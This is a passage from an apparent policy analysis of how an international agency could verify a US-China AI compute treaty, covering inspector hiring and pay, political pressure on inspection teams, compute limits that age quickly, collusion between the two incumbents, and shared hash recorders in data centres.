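The agency would need far fewer experts than a developer, though, and they would not have to know how to build the newest model. Counting chips takes little specialist knowledge. Checking records takes more, but is closer to auditing than to research. The MIRI draft estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, while about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. If those figures are roughly right, most people with relevant training work outside those companies, and an agency looking for 100 inspectors could be selective.

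The agency would probably still depend on Americans and Chinese to design its tests, since they know best how a developer might cheat. This would be less of a problem if each country designed the tests for the other's sites, because it would have the strongest motive to make them work. The outsiders running the tests would have to make sure that they didn't also collect secrets for the country that designed them, which could be harder than running them.

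Pay would be a problem for any of the three arrangements, because international inspectors earn far less than senior engineers at AI companies. But the agency would be small enough to afford competitive salaries. Paying 100 inspectors $500,000 each, the bottom of the industry range that Andersson Sundén and colleagues give, would cost $50 million a year, a third of what Baker estimates the IAEA spent on verification in 2022. Governments might object to paying inspectors several times as much as their own senior officials, but the total would be small compared with the $1.5 billion that the 50,000 chips in Iowa would cost at $30,000 each.

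Keeping inspectors would be harder than hiring them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that the chemical weapons organisation limits its staff to seven years of service and loses expertise as a result. An AI agency could offer permanent contracts, but some inspectors would still leave for companies they had inspected or for those companies' competitors. The agency could pay departing staff to wait a year or two before joining a developer. By then, most of what they knew about specific training runs would be out of date, though they might still remember how to get past the agency's checks.

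### Pressure from powerful friends

A small state may depend on the United States for its defence or on China for much of its trade. If such a state's team found 5,000 undeclared chips in Iowa, Washington could ask that state's government to describe them as spare parts. Beijing could put similar pressure on a team in China, or ask a friendly team in Iowa to look for things unrelated to the agreement.

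The rotation is especially vulnerable because each team works for its own government. One protection is to send the results to all members before the team leaves the site, so its government cannot soften them. The agency's inspectors would work in mixed teams and report to a director, so a patron would have to influence several people from different countries. But an inspector who expected to return to a government job at home might still avoid offending that government's main ally.

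The automatic triggers that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose would spare small states from having to accuse powerful ones. But someone would still have to decide what counts as an anomaly, and a powerful state could press for a threshold that its own sites would never cross. The members would therefore need to agree on the threshold before anyone knew which sites it would affect. Even then, a trigger could not force the United States to admit inspectors.

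### Rules that age quickly

Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical weapons inspection rules of 1997 still largely work because the weapons have changed little, whereas they estimate that AI changes in cycles of 6 to 24 months. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, and developers could then train it without declaring anything.

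The MIRI draft has its members review the whole agreement every three years but allows faster changes in between. The head of the technical body could lower a computing limit at once if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it, and either the United States or China could block approval. This procedure is quick enough for an emergency but lets either country keep an outdated limit.

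An agreement could instead lower the limit by a fixed amount every year unless both incumbents voted to stop it. Under this hypothetical rule, one country could block a halt to the reductions but could no longer preserve the old limit by doing nothing. More sites would come under inspection each year, so twelve visits would soon cover a smaller share of them. Inspection methods would also need regular revision. The joint secretariat could probably revise them fastest because it would have only two governments to persuade, while a rotation might repeat the long dispute over digital cameras under Open Skies.

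### Two incumbents who protect each other

If the United States and China inspected only each other, both might decide they had more to gain from secrecy than from enforcement. Each could overlook an undeclared run in the other's country in return for the same treatment. Or they could explicitly agree to relax their own limits while keeping them for everyone else. Either way, excluded states would continue to restrict their own AI without knowing whether the United States and China were doing the same.

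The MIRI draft has little protection against this. It relies on the incumbents' fear of each other, which is a good reason to expect China to report an American breach that threatened it, but would not help if both wanted to break the same rule. Other states may ask for a challenge inspection, but the United States and China decide whether it takes place. The two can also amend the treaty on their own and choose which other governments may join their discussions. Medium-sized training runs in France or India would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, but French and Indian inspectors would have no such right over runs in the United States or China.

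The draft lets the head of the technical body publish detailed information if that may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. This could expose a secret bargain. However, the council appoints the head and can dismiss them, so a head who used this power against both incumbents would run a considerable risk of dismissal. The council could also admit more members, but only if the United States and China agreed.

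ABACC had a better safeguard, because the IAEA made its own measurements in Argentina and Brazil. No comparable body exists for AI. A rotation would provide some outside evidence, since the nine other states would visit both countries. The agency would provide more. But if the two incumbents refused to admit any outsiders, the others would have to look for a check that required few inspectors.

Harack and colleagues' plan for monitoring a data centre includes equipment that records hashes of the data passing through it. They suggest that the host, the inspecting state and a trusted third party might each supply a recorder, with an automatic alert to all three if the results differed. They propose this as a check on faulty or dishonest equipment, but it could also make collusion harder. An excluded state that owned the third recorder would hold its own list of hashes from Iowa without seeing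 any of the company's data. The United States and China could not later replace the records with false ones unless they also altered the excluded state's list. The two countries could still agree never to open the records, and the excluded state could then prove only that the records existed.
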